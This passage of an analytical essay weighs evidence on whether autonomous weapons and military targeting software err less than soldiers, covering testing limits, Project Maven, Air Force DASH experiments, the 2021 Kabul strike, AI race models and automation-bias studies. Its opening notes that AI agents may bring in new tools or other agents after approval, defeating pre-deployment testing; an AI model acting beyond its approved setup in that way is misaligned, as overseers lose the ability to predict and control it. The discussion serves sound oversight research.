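Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them and concluded that agents weaken all eight. For example, testers assume they know a system's parts, but an agent may bring in new tools or other agents after approval. An agent could therefore pass every required test without giving anyone good grounds to predict its behaviour in the field. The study excludes rule-based software and classical machine learning, so it applies more to decision-support systems like Agent Network than to a simple drone that recognises tanks.

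### Poor records of human error and simulated trials

Supporters of automation can reply that nobody has measured people this carefully. According to IIHS, around half of all crashes, and a third of injury crashes, go unreported. Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as exactly known to find the fewest miles that could be enough, but they explained that it is an estimate that changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Soldiers' errors are harder to count than car crashes (*Measured errors of soldiers and of machines* gives the available figures).

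The reply is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof that machines are competent but assumes that humans are. However, it does not help show that machines are better, because testers need more trials to establish a difference when the human error rate is also uncertain.

One way to compare soldiers with the machine without battlefield records is to test both on the same images, with the same time limits and proportion of real targets. Testers could also see whether both fail on the same cases, which would make a soldier less useful as a check on the machine. But soldiers in a test are not afraid for their lives or exhausted by weeks of fighting, so they may do better than they would in battle, which would make the comparison unfair to the machine.

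Simulation can supply many more trials than a test range. In *TeraSim* (2025), researchers ran a driving program called Autoware Universe through about 6,000 simulated episodes and estimated that it crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. They gave the program perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects because they were testing how it planned its driving, so the simulation left out recognition errors, which are the main worry with a targeting system. A simulator for weapons would have to produce realistic images of smoke, damaged vehicles and farmers carrying tools, and 30,000 runs without a failure would limit the failure rate only for the conditions its designers had simulated. The designers could check the simulator's realism by repeating some of the runs on a test range.

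Simulation is also useful for studying rare and serious events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. Investigators could reconstruct known wrongful engagements in the same way. But this method includes only situations in which people failed. A machine might avoid all of those errors and still attack a target that no soldier would have mistaken for an enemy.

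### What tests could show

Testing is more useful for narrow claims than for broad ones. An army might claim that, in open desert by day, a particular version of its software mistakes other vehicles for tanks less often than trained crews with thermal sights. Testers could check this claim because it specifies the task, the conditions, the kind of error and the human baseline. They would also have to decide beforehand how many trials were enough and what result would mean rejection. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that current testing methods often lack such criteria.

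Richard and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents. They think testing can support claims about a limited set of missions, about restrictions on what an agent may do while it is running, and about how much its behaviour varies between runs, provided that the testing methods mature. They also propose setting conditions under which the evidence expires and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For the desert weapon, the evidence might expire if the software changed, the enemy began to use decoys or the fighting reached a town.

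They argue that some of the evidence about agents can come only from monitoring them in service. Staff could run an advisory system alongside their own work, as with the warning software described earlier. An army could similarly fly an autonomous weapon unarmed and record what it would have attacked, but this would not show how the enemy would try to deceive it once it was armed.

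## Measured errors of soldiers and of machines

No public study appears to have compared people with an autonomous weapon on the same realistic targeting task. Most available figures cover only people or only machines. Armies, researchers and journalists have counted some of the errors soldiers make in war, but they usually don't know how often the soldiers were right. Developers and armed forces have tested software on pictures and in exercises, usually without giving soldiers the same test. People and software did the same task in two American cases. People were better at recognising tanks in one, and one company's software was better at planning missions in the other.

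### Friendly fire and civilians mistaken for fighters

The best-known figure for human error comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when friendly fire killed 35 of the roughly 148 Americans who died in combat, or about 24 per cent. Military writers had often put the share in earlier wars at around 2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress, argued in 1993 that this was too low and that 15 to 20 per cent may have been normal.

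These shares depend on how many soldiers the enemy kills, so they are not error rates. Iraqi forces killed only 113 Americans in 1991. If they had killed ten times as many, the 35 deaths from friendly fire would have been only 3 per cent of the total, although American crews would have been just as likely to fire at their own side. To work out an error rate, researchers would need to know how often crews had a friendly vehicle in their sights and held their fire, which nobody recorded.

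The friendly-fire figure also leaves out civilians. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military. He has attributed roughly half of the incidents caused by American forces to misidentification, meaning that troops mistook civilians for fighters. In most of the others, troops harmed bystanders while attacking a real target. Lewis thinks AI could prevent some of these deaths, and his figure suggests that better identification would save many lives. But like the friendly-fire figure, it is a share of the incidents that went wrong, not of all attacks, so it is not an error rate. If 50 attacks in a year hit misidentified civilians, the error rate would be 5 per cent for an army that made 1,000 attacks and 0.5 per cent for one that made 10,000.

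The count of errors also depends on who investigates. In 2021 Azmat Khan of The New York Times examined the Pentagon's own files on civilian casualties from air strikes, mainly in Iraq and Syria. The files recorded misidentification in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites Khan and her colleagues visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. Those sites may not have been typical, but investigators on the ground can discover that the dead were a family when the aerial video shows only figures near a building. An army that used its own files as the human baseline would probably overstate its soldiers' accuracy, which would make a machine look worse by comparison.

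### The Kabul strike of August 2021

A single well-documented error can show more about causes than these percentages. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the city. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and presented his findings that November. The attack developed roughly as follows.

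1. Intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Corolla. The team controlling the drones noticed Ahmadi's car near a building it associated with Islamic State's Afghan branch.
2. The team followed the car for about eight hours and interpreted ordinary activities as preparations for an attack. A computer bag looked like the one the airport bomber had used. Men loaded containers that the team took for explosives, but reporters later concluded that they held water.
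3. Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home. The team believed that no civilians were there and fired. The video had shown a child at the scene about two minutes earlier, although Said thought that this was easy to miss in real time.

Said blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to see what one expects to see) and poor communication, and found no breach of the law. The strike also would not count as an "unintended engagement" under the Pentagon's definition, because the missile hit the car the team had chosen.

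Better software might well have caught the last error. A program that looks for people in drone video doesn't get tired or become absorbed in following a car, and two minutes might have been long enough for someone to react to its warning. But the program would have had to pick out a small figure from above. It would also detect people near almost any target in a city, and a crew that received warnings all day might start to ignore them.

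Software would have helped less in choosing which car to strike. A program that recognised vehicles perfectly would have identified Ahmadi's car as a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, but the team needed to know whether it was the Corolla in the intelligence report. Software trained to spot suspicious behaviour might also have flagged the computer bag, especially if its developers had added the airport bombing to its training examples. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack a white Corolla that visited certain buildings might have killed the same family even sooner.

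An accurate register of aid organisations' premises could have given the team a reason to doubt its interpretation, if someone had connected it to the video. Some targeting experts made a similar suggestion after a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which US investigators thought American forces had likely carried out. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, these experts hope that an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. According to the same article, the causes of the strike were an ageing target database and a missed note that identified the building as a school. A program that took its targets from that database without such a check would have made the same error.

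Said's own recommendations were mostly organisational, such as giving someone in the strike team the job of challenging its assumptions. An army could do that without new software. Like the ethics training in Iraq, such changes can lower the human error rate against which machines are compared.

### Soldiers and Project Maven

The most direct public comparison between soldiers and targeting software comes from tests of Project Maven that Bloomberg reported in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's report, says human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Another account, carried by Nordot, says the object was a tank and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. The software's training data came largely from deserts.

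Out of 100 tanks, the soldiers would therefore have failed to identify 16, and Maven would have failed to identify 40, or 70 in snow. Snow makes tanks harder for people to recognise too, but neither account gives the soldiers' score in snow, so it is unclear whether the gap between soldiers and software widened.

The accounts also don't say how often soldiers and software mistook something else for a tank. If the soldiers recognised more tanks partly because they were readier to call any large vehicle one, they might also have wrongly attacked more vehicles. The accounts also omit the number of images and the time allowed. The figures reached the public through the press, so outside researchers cannot check them.

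Software can be less accurate than analysts on each image and still find more targets. Suppose that satellite pictures of a region contain 1,000 tanks, and that analysts have time to examine pictures of only 50. If they identified 84 per cent of those, they would find 42. Software that examined every picture and identified 60 per cent of the tanks would find 600. Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, explains that algorithms can exceed people at identifying objects at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy". This is a good reason to let software search the pictures and have analysts check what it finds, but not to let the software attack, because false alarms would also increase with the number of pictures.

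An older accuracy figure for Maven is higher. Its first product, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, searched video from small reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the product was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. There is no human score to compare this with, and the task was different, so the later 60 per cent doesn't mean that the software had become worse.

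Maven has almost certainly improved since 2024, but the recent claims do not show by how much. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's work on imagery in 2023. Its web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists, as one of the project's contributions, making models accurate enough to "meet or exceed" people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The page does not make clear whether NGA has achieved this or is still working towards it, and it gives no test results. NGA has started a pilot programme to accredit such models, and could settle the matter by publishing the scores.

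The most impressive recent figures concern speed and staffing. The Maven Smart System is software that displays Maven's detections and suggests which aircraft or weapon could attack them. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

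CSIS also thinks the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. A staff of 20 that chooses targets as quickly as 2,000 people did might make fewer mistakes, the same number or many more. Nobody can tell which from the 1,000 strikes in Iran until someone establishes how many of them hit the wrong target.

### The test that was confident and mostly wrong

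In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program for recognising missiles on the ground. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program at first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence remained at 90 per cent.

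The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. If the program had reported 25 per cent confidence, an operator would have known to check its results. In the earlier example of Arkin's governor, a drone could treat trucks as an enemy convoy if its software was at least 90 per cent certain. Such a threshold gives little protection when software is this confident but wrong three times out of four.

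The Air Force changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the result doesn't show which caused the failure. Simpson attributed the failure to the wrong training data, which engineers can sometimes correct by adding pictures from more angles. That is harder for weapons than for cars, because pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly create artificial pictures to fill the gap.

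Later retellings have made the test sound more like combat than it was. Air Force Times describes the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson described a trial with a second set of sensor data. He gave no score for human analysts on the overhead images, so the test does not show that people would have done better. However, an analyst who knows what a missile looks like from the side can often work out what it looks like from above. The program was also experimental, and image recognition has improved a great deal since 2021. The result is best read as a historical example of how far a good score can fall when conditions change.

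### The Air Force's planning experiments

The strongest public result in favour of machines comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, companies had about two weeks to build software to help battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force then compared the software's proposals with people's. The first three experiments took place in Las Vegas in 2025.

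| Experiment | Task | Speed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1 | Planning | Seven times as fast with AI | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | Matching weapons to targets | AI: 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people: 3 in about 16 minutes | "On par with human performance" |
| DASH-3 | Plans for varied and unfamiliar problems | AI up to 90% faster; people took about 19 minutes | Best AI tool: 97% viable; people: 48% |

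These are all the Air Force's own claims about software it wanted to develop, and its officers did not always describe the results the same way. The official account of DASH-2, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), says the software was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Both could be true, since people also make unworkable plans, but the Air Force did not publish the human error rate for DASH-2.

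Claude's example of a mistake was proposing an infrared-guided weapon for a day when cloud would block its view. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes him calling such mistakes "fine-tuned types of things". An experienced officer would catch one if he had time to look for it, but two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time, though the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. If 30 per cent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, officers would have to find 1,800 bad ones.

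DASH-3 looks much more decisive. By the Air Force's figures, people's plans failed 52 per cent of the time and the best tool's only 3 per cent. However, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, listed several conditions that made the task hard for people, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The problems went deliberately beyond the participants' normal training. Most had experience of air operations, but some problems involved a drifting navy ship or a mysterious electromagnetic signal, and one participant had only two years' training.
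- They had an hour to solve the problems, under deliberate stress, after reading about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. Many forgot or misremembered it.
- They worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and data that they normally use.

The scenario was new to the software too, and unfamiliar problems under time pressure are common in war. Software that can retrieve every missile's range while the people using it panic has an advantage. But the company with the best tool had also carefully prepared the briefing for it, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the text into a form it could use. In a real crisis, someone would have to do this work before the software could help, and it is unclear whether the Air Force's timings include it.

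The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 per cent appears to cover human plans in general. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives no scores for the other six tools or for the best human crew. If the other six had averaged 50 per cent, the experiment would show that one company had built an excellent planner, but not that AI planners in general outperform people. An air force could buy only the best tool, but it would need to test that tool again on new problems, because some of its lead may have been luck.

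Henley also explains that the simulation could not fully represent weather, the source of Claude's example in the previous experiment, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good foundation, which is praise for an assistant rather than a replacement. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

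Even a perfect score in DASH-3 would be little evidence that the software would avoid wrongful engagements, because the software planned how to carry out a mission, and a tactically excellent plan can still target a family's house. The team in Kabul had a workable plan for hitting Ahmadi's car, but had mistaken him for a threat.

The experiments have continued in 2026, with an emphasis on speed and cooperation. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a related experiment in which the Air Force observed faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that a Space Force member led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers in the latest DASH. Officials said that well-designed software could reduce the crew's mental load, and that they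 had built the programme so that successful tools could move to the classified networks used in operations. Neither account gives a new error rate to compare with the 97 and 48 per cent.

### Results that armed forces do not publish

Armed forces may have better comparisons than those made public. In September 2023 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set an F-16 fighter flown by AI against one flown by a person, with safety pilots aboard the AI's aircraft. They called the test a success but didn't say who won, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024). Such secrecy is typical, though a dogfight against a known opponent tests flying and not the identification of targets.

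Public information is even poorer for loitering munitions, the drones that circle an area and then crash into a target. At least 24 models exist in 16 countries, according to Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used it in combat without human oversight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to publish detailed reports on capabilities and results. Until they do, outsiders cannot test whether such a drone makes fewer errors than a soldier. A government with secret results might have good reason to be confident, but it might also never have run a fair comparison.

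### Intercepting rockets and shells

Machines are better than people at shooting down incoming rockets and shells. A rocket that appears 5 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second arrives in about 17 seconds. In that time the defenders have to detect it, work out its course, aim and fire. Radar and software can do this, but a soldier with an unaided gun would almost always miss, so the difference is clear without thousands of trials.

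How well the machines do it is less certain, because most figures come from the armed forces that use them. Israel has claimed that its Iron Dome system intercepts around 90 per cent of the rockets it engages. Some outside analysts, notably the American physicist Theodore Postol, have argued that the true rate was much lower in the system's early years. Even a much lower rate would far exceed what people could manage by hand.

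The task suits machines for reasons that rarely apply to targets on the ground and don't apply to a gunman in a crowd. A radar can measure an object's speed and course directly, and few civilian objects fly like a shell. Operators can also limit the weapon to one area of sky and warn their own pilots to avoid it.

The machines' advantage is also mostly in missing fewer targets. A person who cannot hit a rocket will not shoot down an airliner by mistake while trying, so a machine could intercept far more rockets and still cause more wrongful engagements. That risk is greater when the weapon also defends against aircraft, as American Patriot missile batteries did in 2003 (*Cases that test the fear of early deployment*). In interception, machines miss fewer targets than people do, but no public comparison shows that they also cause fewer wrongful engagements. For finding and attacking people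 or vehicles on the ground, nobody has publicly shown that machines match people on either kind of error.

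## How partial safety gains could lead to deployment too early

No public evidence yet shows that autonomous weapons make as few errors as humans when attacking people or vehicles on the ground. Critics of early deployment worry that partial safety gains make governments more likely to field them anyway. A government might accept the remaining errors in return for a military advantage, hurry to keep up with a rival, or overestimate the weapon.

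### Trading errors for military advantage

Governments want automated weapons for reasons besides accuracy, such as keeping their own troops out of danger. Suppose a government values an average attack by soldiers at b₁ and an average attack by the machine at b₂, and that each wrongful engagement costs it c. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the soldiers' and the machine's attacks that are wrongful, the government prefers the machine when

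b₂ − p₂c > b₁ − p₁c, which means p₂ < p₁ + (b₂ − b₁)/c.

If the machine offers no extra military value, the last term is zero and the government waits until the machine's error rate is as low as soldiers'. If it offers any extra value, the government will accept more errors than soldiers make. For example, if 10 per cent of soldiers' attacks are wrongful, and the machine's extra value per attack is a twentieth of the loss from a wrongful attack, the government will accept a machine with an error rate of up to 15 per cent.

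A government that cares little about foreign civilians has a small c and will accept an even worse machine. But a machine's errors might also have worse consequences for a government than a soldier's. If public anger made those consequences twice as bad, the limit in this example would fall to 7.5 per cent, which is stricter than parity. Whether deployment comes too early therefore depends on the consequences the government faces for the machine's errors, and it may face none for errors that nobody discovers.

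### Fewer errors per attack but more attacks

An army may also attack more often once it has the weapon. Suppose that soldiers make 1,000 attacks a year, of which 100 are wrongful. The government rejects a machine with an error rate of 20 per cent but fields it when the rate falls to 12 per cent. Because the machine is cheap and puts no troops at risk, the army makes 3,000 attacks a year, of which 360 are wrongful.

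| Who attacks | Attacks a year | Error rate | Wrongful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Machine when first fielded | 3,000 | 12% | 360 |
| Machine after passing parity | 3,000 | 8% | 240 |
| Machine at the break-even rate | 3,000 | 3.3% | 100 |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 20 to 12 per cent made it safer, but also led the government to field it, and wrongful attacks rose from 100 to 360. Matching the soldiers' error rate would not be enough to prevent a rise, because even at 8 per cent the machine would make 240 wrongful attacks. Since it makes three times as many attacks as the soldiers did, its error rate must be less than a third of theirs for wrongful attacks to fall below 100.

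Autonomous weapons could also increase the number of wars. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) discusses the concern that they will make war less costly to wage, so that tension between rival states more often leads to fighting. If so, a fair count would include every wrongful attack in wars that would not otherwise have happened.

The best reply is that the added attacks may replace more harmful ones. Suppose that, without the machine, the army would also have fired 1,000 artillery barrages, 300 of which would have hit civilians. It would then have made 400 wrongful attacks, so the machine would be an improvement even at 12 per cent. In 2019, American officials similarly suggested that an autonomous weapon might be more discriminating than a minefield or a barrage.

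The reply is also stronger when the army has a fixed number of targets to destroy. At an error rate of 8 per cent, the machine hits 2,760 lawful targets in its 3,000 attacks. Soldiers would need about 3,070 attacks to hit that many, and about 307 of those would be wrongful, compared with the machine's 240. An army facing an invasion by 2,760 tanks could reasonably consider the machine the better choice once its error rate falls below the soldiers'. For an army hunting suspected insurgents, the total number of wrongful attacks matters more than the error rate, because the army can keep adding names to its list as attacks become easier.

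To settle the question for a real weapon, investigators would need to know what the army would have done without it. That is even harder to establish than an error rate, and a government can easily claim that the army would have fired a barrage instead.

### The race to be first

A government may also field a weapon early because it fears that a rival will do so first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this kind of pressure for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model is not about weapons, but it shows how competitors who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. It works as follows:

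1. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding a disaster if that team wins.
2. Precautions slow a team down. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.
3. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
4. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains that an enmity of 0.4 means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

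Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below 0.3, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. If the rival lets the leader win, it expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose any higher level, the rival would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore settles on 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent.

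In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of a disaster rises to 75 per cent. If the lead doubles instead, the safety level rises to 1, which means the leader is completely safe.

According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams can also increase the danger. Extra teams and extra enmity matter most when taking risks contributes more to winning than skill does. The danger also increases as teams learn more about each other. This weakens the case for rival armies sharing information about their automated weapons, although sharing might also reduce enmity.

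The model fits weapons imperfectly. An army that fields a good drone second can still use it, so losing the race matters less than in the model. But the model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, which gives them a reason to be careful. When a drone attacks a bus in another country, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision to field it. A government may therefore take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

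### How a safety advance can increase the risk

In the original model, a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose researchers make the technology safer for everyone, so that such a team has only an 80 per cent chance of causing one. Skipping precautions is now less dangerous for the rival, which makes overtaking more attractive. To stay ahead, the leader has to reduce its own safety level from 0.5 to 0.25. The chance of a disaster becomes 80 per cent × 0.75, or 60 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the advance.

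The table continues the calculation for larger advances, with the lead still at 0.2 and enmity at 0.4.

| Chance of disaster without precautions | Leader's safety level | Actual chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 48% |
| 40% | 0.20 | 32% |

The effect reverses because the rival's safety level cannot fall below 0. Once the leader has cut its own level to 0.2, it stays ahead even of a rival at 0 and has no reason to cut further. Additional advances then reduce the danger. In this example, the risk drops below its original 50 per cent only when advances bring the chance of a disaster without precautions below 62.5 per cent, so a small advance makes things worse. Economists use the term risk compensation for taking less care because something has become safer, as when a driver goes faster because he is wearing a seat belt.

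The result assumes that the teams mind losing to each other and that precautions slow them down. If either assumption were false, the leader would take full precautions in every row. The second assumption also matters in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which builds on work by Trager and colleagues on the tradeoff between safety and performance. In its model, developers stay safe even when their capabilities are similar, provided the tradeoff is small or absent. If the tradeoff is significant, which the paper treats as more likely, subsidies that bring competitors closer in capability encourage them to cut corners on safety.

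Some safety precautions reduce a weapon's performance more than others. Better recognition software reduces it little, because an army does not want to waste a missile on a tractor. But a drone that must take a second look or wait for an operator's approval may let its target escape. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken these checks than to weaken recognition. Vold and Harris report a similar argument by Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model. He thinks a close race discourages the front-runner from pausing for safety work or adding safeguards that make its system less effective. A team with a large lead could do both without losing it.

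Slowing down also has risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies developing advanced AI, and it treats the danger of each month a system is in use separately from the danger of each step to a more capable system. A slower developer knows more about safety at each step but also spends more months there, so delay reduces the overall risk only if the extra knowledge lowers it by more than the extra months raise it.

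For the army in the earlier example, the best time to pause is before it fields the weapon, when soldiers make 100 wrongful attacks a year. If it fields the weapon at 12 per cent and then stops improving it, there will be 360 wrongful attacks a year. Someone who wants to slow the development of a weapon already in service should therefore also want the army to use it less in the meantime.

### Too much trust, then too little

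So far, the government knows the weapon's error rate and accepts it. It might also field a weapon because it thinks the rate is lower than it is. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how trust in a new technology may change over time. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He divides the process into three periods:

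- **Hype.** People think that the technology works better than it does. Armies may field it too early, and operators may stop looking for its mistakes.
- **Trust gap.** Accidents and disappointments reduce trust while the technology keeps improving, so people now think that it works worse than it does. Horowitz's historical example is the Union Army in the American Civil War, whose leading generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loading and repeating rifles.
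- **Calibration.** With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

Horowitz expects the greatest danger to strategic stability in the first period. He thinks fast technical progress might reduce the danger by making accidents less likely, and very slow progress might reduce it because armed forces would see that the systems were not ready. He sees the biggest risk in between, when enthusiasm is enough to prompt deployment but the algorithms still have serious safety problems. This is close to the worry about partial safety gains, although Horowitz blames enthusiasm rather than a deliberate decision to accept errors. Geist and Lohn similarly describe a break-in period, soon after a capability appears, when errors are worst.

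The three periods are a way of thinking about trust rather than a measured pattern, and Horowitz calls his diagram notional. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never had a hype period because they improved steadily and expectations rose with them. He also thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, since it would encourage officers to question an alarm.

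Governments will also differ in the risks they take. As he and colleagues did in 2019, Horowitz expects fewer dangerous uses of AI from states confident of their second-strike capability (their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might find automation more tempting than states with safer arsenals. Autocrats might also want it because they distrust their own soldiers. He calls the link with second-strike confidence an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far about how states will use AI in their nuclear forces.

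As targeting software improves, people can also become worse at catching its remaining errors. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and an officer catches 60 of the errors. The other 40 lead to wrongful attacks. After an update, only 50 recommendations are wrong, but the officer has come to expect good advice and catches just 5 of them. Wrongful attacks rise from 40 to 45, although the software makes half as many errors. A version with only 30 errors would reduce wrongful attacks even if the officer caught none.

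Some experiments support this worry. Horowitz cites work by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people did better at a monitoring task without help than with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other reliable instruments contradicted it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. These findings do not show that better software usually makes the combined performance of people and software worse, since the software's own errors also become rarer.

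### Experiments with aircraft identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on this subject with a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether pictures showed their own side's aircraft or an enemy's. They first learned to compare features such as the wings and tail, then did five practice rounds with feedback.

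In each of the next ten rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and give an answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They varied at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer.

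People who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25 per cent for people with more, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident. This could matter for early deployment because many officers and officials will know a little about AI when the first systems arrive.

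However, the figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice. They were also more likely to switch when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but a government could gain the same trust by exaggerating how well it had tested a weapon.

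Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, they followed wrong AI advice in the following shares of cases:

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
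| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as an estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second row is more useful for judging how well a person would check a machine, because following advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. By that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept a machine's mistake. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the matched members of the public responded to the two kinds of adviser almost equally.

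Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot show this. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The groups also took the test three years apart. The cadets were students answering a voluntary survey for a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes could not harm anyone.

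A bigger limitation for judging early deployment is that participants worked with an adviser too briefly to become complacent. An officer who has seen a system give good advice for six months may stop checking it, but ten rounds could not show whether the cadets would do the same. The experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they missed a target because the machine did not mention it.

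### Do armed forces trust machines too little?

Horowitz's main reply to fears about automation is that "militaries want their systems to work". They test weapons strictly and want control over their most destructive ones. He says that fear that AI can't be fully validated is a key obstacle to the US military adopting it. If militaries are that cautious, a partial safety gain may not persuade them, and people may die because a good system goes unused.

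The cadets' results seem at first to support this reply. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. Both groups therefore appear to have trusted the AI too little.

But these two figures probably exaggerate the distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, though their totals look too large for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there would be roughly 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and they counted 516. If the count included cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet, many of the apparent rejections came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers also acknowledge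 that people may ignore advice because they are confident in their own answer rather than because they distrust the machine.

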